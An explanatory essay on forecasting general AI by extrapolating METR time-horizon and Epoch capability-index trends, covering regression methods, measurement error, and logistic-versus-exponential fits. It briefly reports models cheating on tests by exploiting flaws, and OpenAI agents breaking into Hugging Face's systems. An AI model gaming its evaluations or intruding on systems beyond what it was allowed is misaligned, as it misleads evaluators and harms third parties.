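# Extrapolating exponential trends in AI to general AI: the methodological critique

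## The steps from a trend to a forecast of general AI

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways people forecast artificial intelligence. Researchers measure how well AI systems perform over several years, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend it into the future. Some forecasters extend the curve as far as general AI, meaning a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and then use the resulting date to draw conclusions about danger. Critics think a handful of data points is far too little to support this reasoning. They also doubt that growth has to stay smooth, or that the quantity being measured has much to do with general intelligence.

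The inference has six steps:

1. Choose a measure of what AI systems can do.
2. Plot the scores of the best systems against their release dates.
3. Fit a curve to the points.
4. Extend the curve beyond the last point.
5. Read some height on the curve as general AI.
6. Draw a conclusion about risk from the date at which the curve gets there.

A person can accept the curve and still reject what somebody else reads off it.

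### Measures and growth curves

A forecaster needs a measure that AI systems won't max out in a year or two. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, don't meet this requirement. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035 because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough for that year's systems.

Forecasters therefore rely on two other measures. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself needs. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The usual example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),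 from the research group Epoch AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, popularized the time horizon as a measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On their fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days.

That line is an exponential. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. If y₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double), then after time t

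y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/d)

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, this curve becomes a straight line that a forecaster can extend with a ruler. The line's slope is proportional to 1/d.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out almost the same and then levels off at a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

Long before the date m, the logistic curve doubles every d, as the exponential does. At m, its inflection point, the curve reaches half the ceiling, and its growth per unit of time stops rising and starts to fall.

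Superexponential growth has a doubling time that itself keeps shrinking. If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

T(n) = d · (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes time d and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, then infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, d/(1 − q). With a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter than the last, the quantity passes every finite value within 40 months. If each is 20% shorter, it does so within 20 months. In a discussion under METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the paper's authors said they left out a superexponential forecast because the data could not show whether growth speeds up by 10% or 20% per doubling, so the answer would have come from the forecasters' prior opinions.

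### From sixteen hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gave the new figure as sixteen hours. Kwa and colleagues had chosen one working month, about 167 hours, as the horizon to forecast, partly because new employees begin to earn their keep after roughly that long. The distance between the two is

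167 / 16 ≈ 10.4 ≈ 2^3.4

or 3.4 doublings. For the doubling time, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers two values: seven months over the long run, and possibly four months in 2024. At four months per doubling, a month-long horizon arrives after about 13.5 months, in the summer of 2027. At seven months it takes about 24, which means the spring of 2028.

This calculation assumes, among other things, that the sixteen-hour figure is right. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimated about 12 hours for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans a factor of twelve, or 3.6 doublings, so the uncertainty about a single model is as wide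 as the whole distance in the example. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the test.

The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value. Halving the starting value delays the forecast date by one doubling time, which is four to seven months. Kwa and colleagues tested both changes for o1, an earlier model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At the past rate of growth, a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would have added 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would have added another 4.8.

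The example also assumes that a 50% success rate is good enough. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at about four hours for 80% success. A one-month horizon is 5.4 doublings from there, which lengthens the wait to between 21 and 38 months.

A capability index, the ECI, offers another way to estimate the doubling time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI reports that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, these rates imply a doubling time of roughly four months. This only weakly confirms the faster trend, because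 the rule comes from models on METR's chart.

The largest assumption is that the doubling goes on at all. Nothing in the sum bears on that.

### Who extends the curves, and how firmly

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was doing this long before anyone had measured a time horizon. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His explanation is a feedback loop. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so each grows in proportion to itself, which makes the growth exponential. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, which pushes up the growth rate. The curve he fitted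 is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the trend gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. Kurzweil estimates the human brain's capacity at 2 · 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. He therefore forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain around 2023.

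This is a forecast about hardware, which Kurzweil called "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design, so his forecast of general AI also depends on a separate argument about neuroscience. He also addressed the objection that exponentials run out. He granted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that another takes over when one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential.

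*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Ray Kurzweil's repeated claim that an AI will do everything a human can do by 2029, and his prediction that the Singularity will come in 2045. At that point, he says, people will merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. He believes the trend makes this inevitable.

METR's chart now has a much wider audience than Kurzweil's ever had. The Indian Express describes investors who search it for signs of a boom or a slump, optimists who cite it as proof that general AI is close, and people worried about safety who see it as a sign of coming catastrophe. METR's own researchers were more restrained. They gave estimates from under 1% to around 10% for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would start in 2026.

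Cotra, who works at METR, used the trend cautiously. In January 2026 she took the long-run trend as a baseline, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and set her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative. Her caution did not prevent the error, but she had forecast a specific quantity with a range, so the error could be found within weeks.

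Kwa and colleagues take a position similar to hers. Their central date for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said this interval left out most of their uncertainty because it did not account for future changes in the trend or for whether their tasks resemble real work. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main authors still stood by the slope and by a date of around 2030 on the long-run trend, but called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

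Some forecasts use the trend to date a much larger development than a benchmark score. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation leaves perhaps less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If it came that fast, he expected it to go badly and probably kill everyone. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. His conclusion goes far beyond Cotra's 24 hours, and the trend line supports only a small part of that step.

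### Objections to each step

Critics say the measure overstates what AI systems can do. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and can be scored automatically. Naam compares them with records from inside AI companies, where models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. A defender can answer that a fixed gap between the benchmark and real work only delays the forecast date. Naam puts the gap at OpenAI at 33-fold, which is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But that answer works only if the gap stays fixed, and Naam argues that it is widening. If he is right, the benchmark trend is steeper than the trend for real work, and a forecast that extrapolates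 it is unreliable.

The plot also contains few points. Kwa and colleagues had twelve frontier models for 2019 to 2025 and seven for the faster trend of 2024–2025, in which they expressed little confidence. They were more confident in the long-run slope. An easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so errors in the choice of tasks shift the line up or down more than they change its slope.

METR fits an exponential curve because its staff have seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of a logistic curve gives very little information about where the ceiling lies. A critic can accept both reasons but conclude from the second that the good fit of an exponential is no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

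Marcus objects to extending the trend into the future. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not go on doubling until college. Shortages of energy or chips could similarly slow AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential does end, but seldom at the moment a forecaster is looking at it, and that a critic who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it. Progress could also speed up, as in the 2025 scenario AI 2027, where AI systems accelerate AI research.

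No point on the time-horizon curve corresponds to general AI, because a system that can do every task an expert can do, however long, has no longest task. Its time horizon is infinite, as Kwa and colleagues observe, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The forecaster must either choose a finite horizon to represent general AI or switch to a superexponential curve. For the superexponential option, the METR author's note of January 2026 reports that in one well-known forecasting model, the single parameter that governs how superexponential the growth is can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A forecaster who chooses a finite horizon must estimate the remaining time to general AI without the trend. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, for example, counts the months to a one-month horizon and then adds "a few years" to reach general AI.

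Critics also doubt that the measured tasks are a good stand-in for general AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write their own emails if AI systems can do most hour-long tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Treating success on verifiable tasks as a step towards success on tasks that call for judgment risks the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal.

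Even if the forecast date is right, a conclusion about danger needs a further premise, for instance that such a system would pursue harmful ends or that people could not control it. Some arguments for AI risk rest on such premises and use no trend. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in which machines design their own successors without human help. His argument depends on whether machines could do this, not on a fitted curve. Other evidence comes from the behaviour of existing systems. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reports that its safety research effort grew markedly after it responded to the incident. Refuting every extrapolation would undermine the predicted dates but would not affect these arguments.

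## What the plotted numbers measure

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate that depends on several measurements and choices. METR collects tasks, times people doing them, and has an AI model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, reads one number off the curve, and plots that number against the model's release date. The conclusions that can be drawn from the line through the points depend on these earlier steps, though arguments about the chart usually concern the line itself.

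### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* breaks down the 2025 study's 170 tasks by source. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take a software engineer between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes one of the long tasks. The task is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

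METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues gave them up to eight hours. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours, while their ordinary average is two hours 20 minutes.

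METR then runs each model six times on every task, using a program that gives it tools. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.

The next step is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some other quantity. Let p be the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. METR fits

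ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A stronger model has a higher α. The other parameter, β, is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

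Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, is an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 1.39 / 3.4, or 0.41, and α is 3.3. These two values determine the rest of the curve, on which the model should succeed at about 96% of one-minute tasks, 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

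Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates and draws a straight line through them. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates play no part in the regressions that estimate the horizons. METR therefore found the exponential growth in the data rather than assuming it, and Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge it.

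The doubling time depends on the period measured. The 2025 study put it at 207 days for 2019 to 2025. By METR's count, horizons grew about sixfold in the next nine months, doubling every three and a half months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a commentary on the January 2026 figures, puts growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). It predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, took up a sizable share of the computing budget.

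### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Marcus and Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but think the vertical axis makes no sense. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. They suggest that one could create a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both. Its four-minute horizon would then only reflect which tasks METR picked. They also ask where songwriting would go on the axis, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years, on and off, on "Hallelujah".

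They are right about the level, and METR's own results support this. In the January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On one set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it, which Kwa still can't explain, since price should rise with the hours of work.

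The graph may still be useful for prediction, though Marcus and Davis conclude that it isn't, because a choice of tasks that lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Something close to this happened when a forecaster computed horizons from another benchmark, WeirdML. They were almost four times as long as METR's but doubled about every five months, which is near METR's rate. An error changes the doubling time only if it differs between older and newer models.

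Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the human times. METR recruited 140 people for its earlier work on HCAST, mostly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 study had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalize to all software engineers from so few people in one social circle. He also objects that METR paid the participants by the hour, so slow workers earned more.

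METR paid its workers by the hour, but bonuses gave them a reason to work quickly. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, taking an extra hour earns $100 but risks the $400 bonus for being fastest. The times could still easily be off. METR thinks its workers were slower than people who already know the project, which makes the times too long. Leaving out failed attempts makes them too short, since some of those people would have needed longer. Kwa adds that ordinary averages would have raised the times by about a quarter. These problems matter for estimating what Claude can do in an afternoon, but they have very little effect on the doubling time as long as the errors are about the same for short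 and long tasks.

The task lengths may not be accurate. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and Kwa's note mentions a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks are in this group. Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so even an error that grows with length has little effect on the long-run trend. That answer works for the long-run trend, but less well for recent growth. Suppose the expert estimates for long tasks are twice what they should be, and models progress from the short tasks to the long ones within a year. If the chart shows a doubling every four months, or three that year, one of the three comes from the experts' error, and the true doubling time is six months.

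Contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a task or its solution during training, could also change the slope of the trend line. Witkin notes that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's study, Witkin could identify 35, of which 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Contamination would affect only the line's level if every model had memorized the same answers, but the answers have had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

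Training aimed at such tasks is harder to rule out. Marcus and Davis suspect that AI companies have been producing large amounts of practice data for software benchmarks in particular. Kwa more or less agrees. Companies can use any task that can be scored automatically for reinforcement learning, so a benchmark that didn't overstate the models' ability would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training material. If companies do more of this training every year, the horizon will grow faster than the models' ability at other work. This seems to be the most serious objection to the measure, because METR can't settle it by timing more people or running the models more often.

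Witkin's other main complaint is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They involve no other agents, seldom penalize a single mistake, and rarely limit the resources a model can use. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for 16 such kinds of "messiness", and on the messier half no model in the 2025 study got above a 30% success rate. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. It would have given readers a better idea of how capable the models were, but it covers only one point in time, and a low success rate is compatible with fast growth. Naam uses records from real work, which are more direct evidence about growth, to argue that the benchmark also overstates the rate of improvement.

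### Few long tasks, and the choice of 50%

METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. For the best models, the suite has been running out of longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The longest tasks in the enlarged suite take people about 30 hours.

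The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 66, results from this shortage. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to eight or to 20. The range from eight to 20 hours spans 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the faster rate. The slightly earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 had the same problem. Its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

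More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000 at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

The horizon also depends on the success rate used to define it. For Opus 4.5, moving from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of nearly 11, to 27 minutes. The Decoder notes that this is about the same as for older models. The regression could produce this pattern even if Opus 4.5 is more reliable than its predecessors. It has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. When a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, β falls, and the 80% horizon can drop even though the model does no worse on short tasks. Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and says a more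 flexible curve would be better.

For work where mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is far too low. Kwa thinks some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure is meaningless because it depends entirely on the shape of a curve that METR fitted to much lower success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them.

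A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set. If only length mattered and the runs were independent, a model's runs on a task would all end the same way about 60% of the time, but they do so 83% of the time. So something other than length makes a task hard for an AI model, and repeated runs of the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs would.

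### Equal multiples of time are unequal steps in difficulty

METR's regression assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the regression with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. All the models share the same spline:

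ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line.

They also fitted a richer model based on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In their model, each task has its own difficulty. Human time predicts part of it, the group of related tasks it belongs to accounts for another part, and the rest is particular to the task. The model also allows for repeated runs tending to end alike.

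To compare the methods, they divided the 79 groups of tasks into five sets, fitted each method to four sets and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their methods were more accurate than a slightly improved version of METR's regression on all 12 measures. For most individual models, the difference was too small to be sure of.

The fitted conversion is close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The new methods substantially change the estimates for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals.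 For the strongest models, the estimates barely change.

The same paper also gives evidence that the flat stretch did not inflate growth around 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing it. Nguyen and Fithian took each model's estimated ability, α, without converting it into time, and found that after rescaling it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match). METR's regression can't bend to follow the flat stretch, so it can't exaggerate progress there. The published points are better understood as a measure of ability on this set of tasks, with the axis labeled in minutes.

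A forecast in hours assumes that ability will keep rising at the same pace and that each doubling of task length will keep adding the same amount of difficulty. Nobody has measured how difficulty changes with length beyond about 30 hours in this suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. Once a model passes 30 hours, the rest of the forecast to a one-month horizon depends on this unmeasured range. Suppose that above 16 hours each doubling of length adds twice as much difficulty as before. Models improving at the same pace would then take eight months to double their horizon instead of four, and going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon would take 27 months instead of 13.5. If each doubling added only half as much difficulty, it would take under seven months.

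The analysis only partly addresses construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. It assumes that the tasks are representative of real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next. Marcus and Witkin dispute both assumptions.

### Whether growth is exponential depends on the unit

Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, avoids human time altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, start from the problem that a single benchmark works only over a narrow range. A bad model and a terrible model both score 0% on a hard test, and two excellent ones both approach 100% on an easy test. Their method joins many benchmarks together through the models that have taken more than one of them. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a number k for how sharply scores on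 it rise with capability. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce the known scores. This gives every model a capability score, including models that never took the same test.

Recent progress on this scale has been nearly linear. At five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, a gain of 14 points in a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in the horizon. The same models' progress is therefore roughly linear on this scale but exponential when measured by the horizon.

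Nor does the ECI data favour the straight line. Define a new capability score E = 2^(C/5) and a new difficulty F = 2^(D/5). The formula for the expected score becomes

E^m / (E^m + F^m), where m = 5k / ln 2

This gives the same prediction for every model on every benchmark, but E grows exponentially wherever C grows linearly. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore describe the same yearly progress in AI capability as a sevenfold increase, if they prefer E, or a rise of 14 points, if they prefer C.

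Plotting the success rate on a fixed task gives yet another shape. The table shows a hypothetical series of models that gains 14 ECI points a year, assuming the five-point rule and a β of 0.4, which is close to the value for Opus 4.5.

| Year | ECI | 80% horizon | Success at a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 30 minutes | 27% |
| 1 | 164 | 3.5 hours | 53% |
| 2 | 178 | 24 hours | 77% |
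| 3 | 192 | 169 hours | 91% |

Progress is steady in the ECI column, accelerates in the horizon column, and slows in the last column because success rates cannot exceed 100%. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, from 23% to 46%. They could double it only once more, to 92%, however much they improved.

Gregory Lewis bases a general objection on this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). To say that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall", one needs a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. A small gain on a benchmark may correspond to a huge gain in what a model can do, or the reverse. Where even one success would be transformative,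 as with scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far more than going from occasionally to usually.

The objection is sound against anyone who says, without naming a unit, that AI or intelligence is growing exponentially. But Lewis accepts that the scores still rank the models roughly correctly, since a higher score usually indicates a better model. The objection also does not affect dates, or lags such as the number of months by which one company trails another. If models first complete half of a certain set of week-long tasks in March 2027, the date is the same whether the axis shows hours, ECI points or anything else.

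Stretching the axis smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp bend at one particular date, so findings about changes of pace are less sensitive to the choice of scale. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI examines four measures of capability and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the time the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. Because the bend appears on several scales, it is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

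The choice of unit matters most when a forecast extends beyond the data. Straight-line extrapolations in ECI points and in log hours give the same date only if five ECI points continue to correspond to one doubling in hours. That relationship describes past models, but above the range of METR's tasks it is a guess about the same unmeasured conversion that Nguyen and Fithian worry about.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the measurements into this range. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so errors in human time may do the most harm at the top of the scale. But researchers can use the new tasks to check whether difficulty keeps rising with length as it did below 30 hours. If it does, that would support a forecast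 of a one-month horizon much more strongly than testing any number of new models on the old tasks could.

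## Telling an exponential from a curve that levels off

If the time horizon of AI systems followed a logistic curve with its ceiling at 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and colleagues chose as their milestone, it would approach the milestone but never pass it. In the spring of 2026, when METR's estimate for the best model was about 16 hours, this curve would have been only about 10% below a pure exponential. METR's measurements are far too rough to detect that difference.

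### How a ceiling shows up in the data

Let E(t) be the exponential that a logistic curve follows early on, and K its ceiling. The curve's value at any time is then

y(t) = E(t) · (1 − y(t)/K)

The curve falls below the exponential it followed early on by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. At 90% of the ceiling, it is 90% below, a factor of ten or about 3.3 doublings.

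The table compares an exponential that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months with a logistic curve that levels off at 167 hours. The logistic curve also passes through 16 hours and had the same doubling time early on.

| Months later | Exponential (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 29 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 128 | 77 | 0.7 |
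| 16 | 256 | 105 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 512 | 129 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 146 | 2.8 |

After a year, the exponential is at 128 hours and the curve that levels off is at 77. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often creates a factor of two of uncertainty in either direction, so a measurement of 100 hours would be compatible with both curves. They separate clearly only after the inflection point, at about month 13.

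A trend line is fitted to many models, and some of the errors are shared by all of them and cancel out, so the line is more certain than any single point on it. But at a horizon of one hour, the logistic curve in the example is only 0.6% below its exponential, so the older models contain almost no information about the ceiling. That information has to come from the newest few models, which METR measures least reliably.

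Some errors also affect the newest models more than the older ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regression, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Other reasonable curves for the success rate would lower the recent horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also noisy, so the longest ones are probably overestimates, and the strongest models' horizons depend on them. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

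A 30% reduction is half a doubling. One doubling time before its inflection point, a logistic curve is about that far below the exponential it initially follows. An error of that size in the task lengths could therefore hide the start of a plateau or make one appear where there is none.

### Why nobody could date the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists had a similar problem in 2020, even with daily data and a much better understanding of the mechanism. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading.

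They used a standard epidemic model and added lockdown. Infected people infect others at a rate β and recover or die at a combined rate r + μ. Healthy people go into confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Early in the epidemic, when few people have had the disease, the number of infected people peaks at this time after the lockdown starts:

t = 1/(p + q) · ln( βq / ((r + μ)(p + q) − βp) )

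The problem is that the denominator is the difference between two quantities of similar size. As it approaches zero, the peak moves far into the future, and when it is negative, the lockdown slows the epidemic but never stops it. With the paper's values of β = 0.425 a day, q = 0.062 and r + μ = 0.021, the peak comes after 62 days if 0.2% of confined people leave confinement each day, after 87 days if 0.3% leave, and never if 0.35% leave. Nobody could measure that rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

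Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past data well and gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April. The government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, which may have helped bring it about. So the forecast may have been reasonable under the earlier restrictions it assumed.

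Better data alone would not have made the forecast precise. The same team simulated an epidemic with no measurement error, fitted the model to its growth phase, and still got a wide range of possible outcomes. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

Their other finding, which is more useful for reading METR's chart, is that the early part of a slowdown looks the same whether growth is approaching a peak or passing from a fast exponential to a slower one. A logistic curve cannot represent a shift to a slower exponential, because it has to level off. If the growth of AI time horizons slowed next year, a logistic fit would show a ceiling whether or not there was one. The slowdown that one commentary predicts for 2026 or 2027 would be of this kind.

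AI progress does not follow the equations of an epidemic, so the comparison has limits. But epidemiologists know that an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and roughly how many people there are, while nobody has a comparable number for AI.

### A ceiling of three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026). Their best-fitting curve has an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They used the 15 models that METR's original data classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve but reported an inflection point far in the future.

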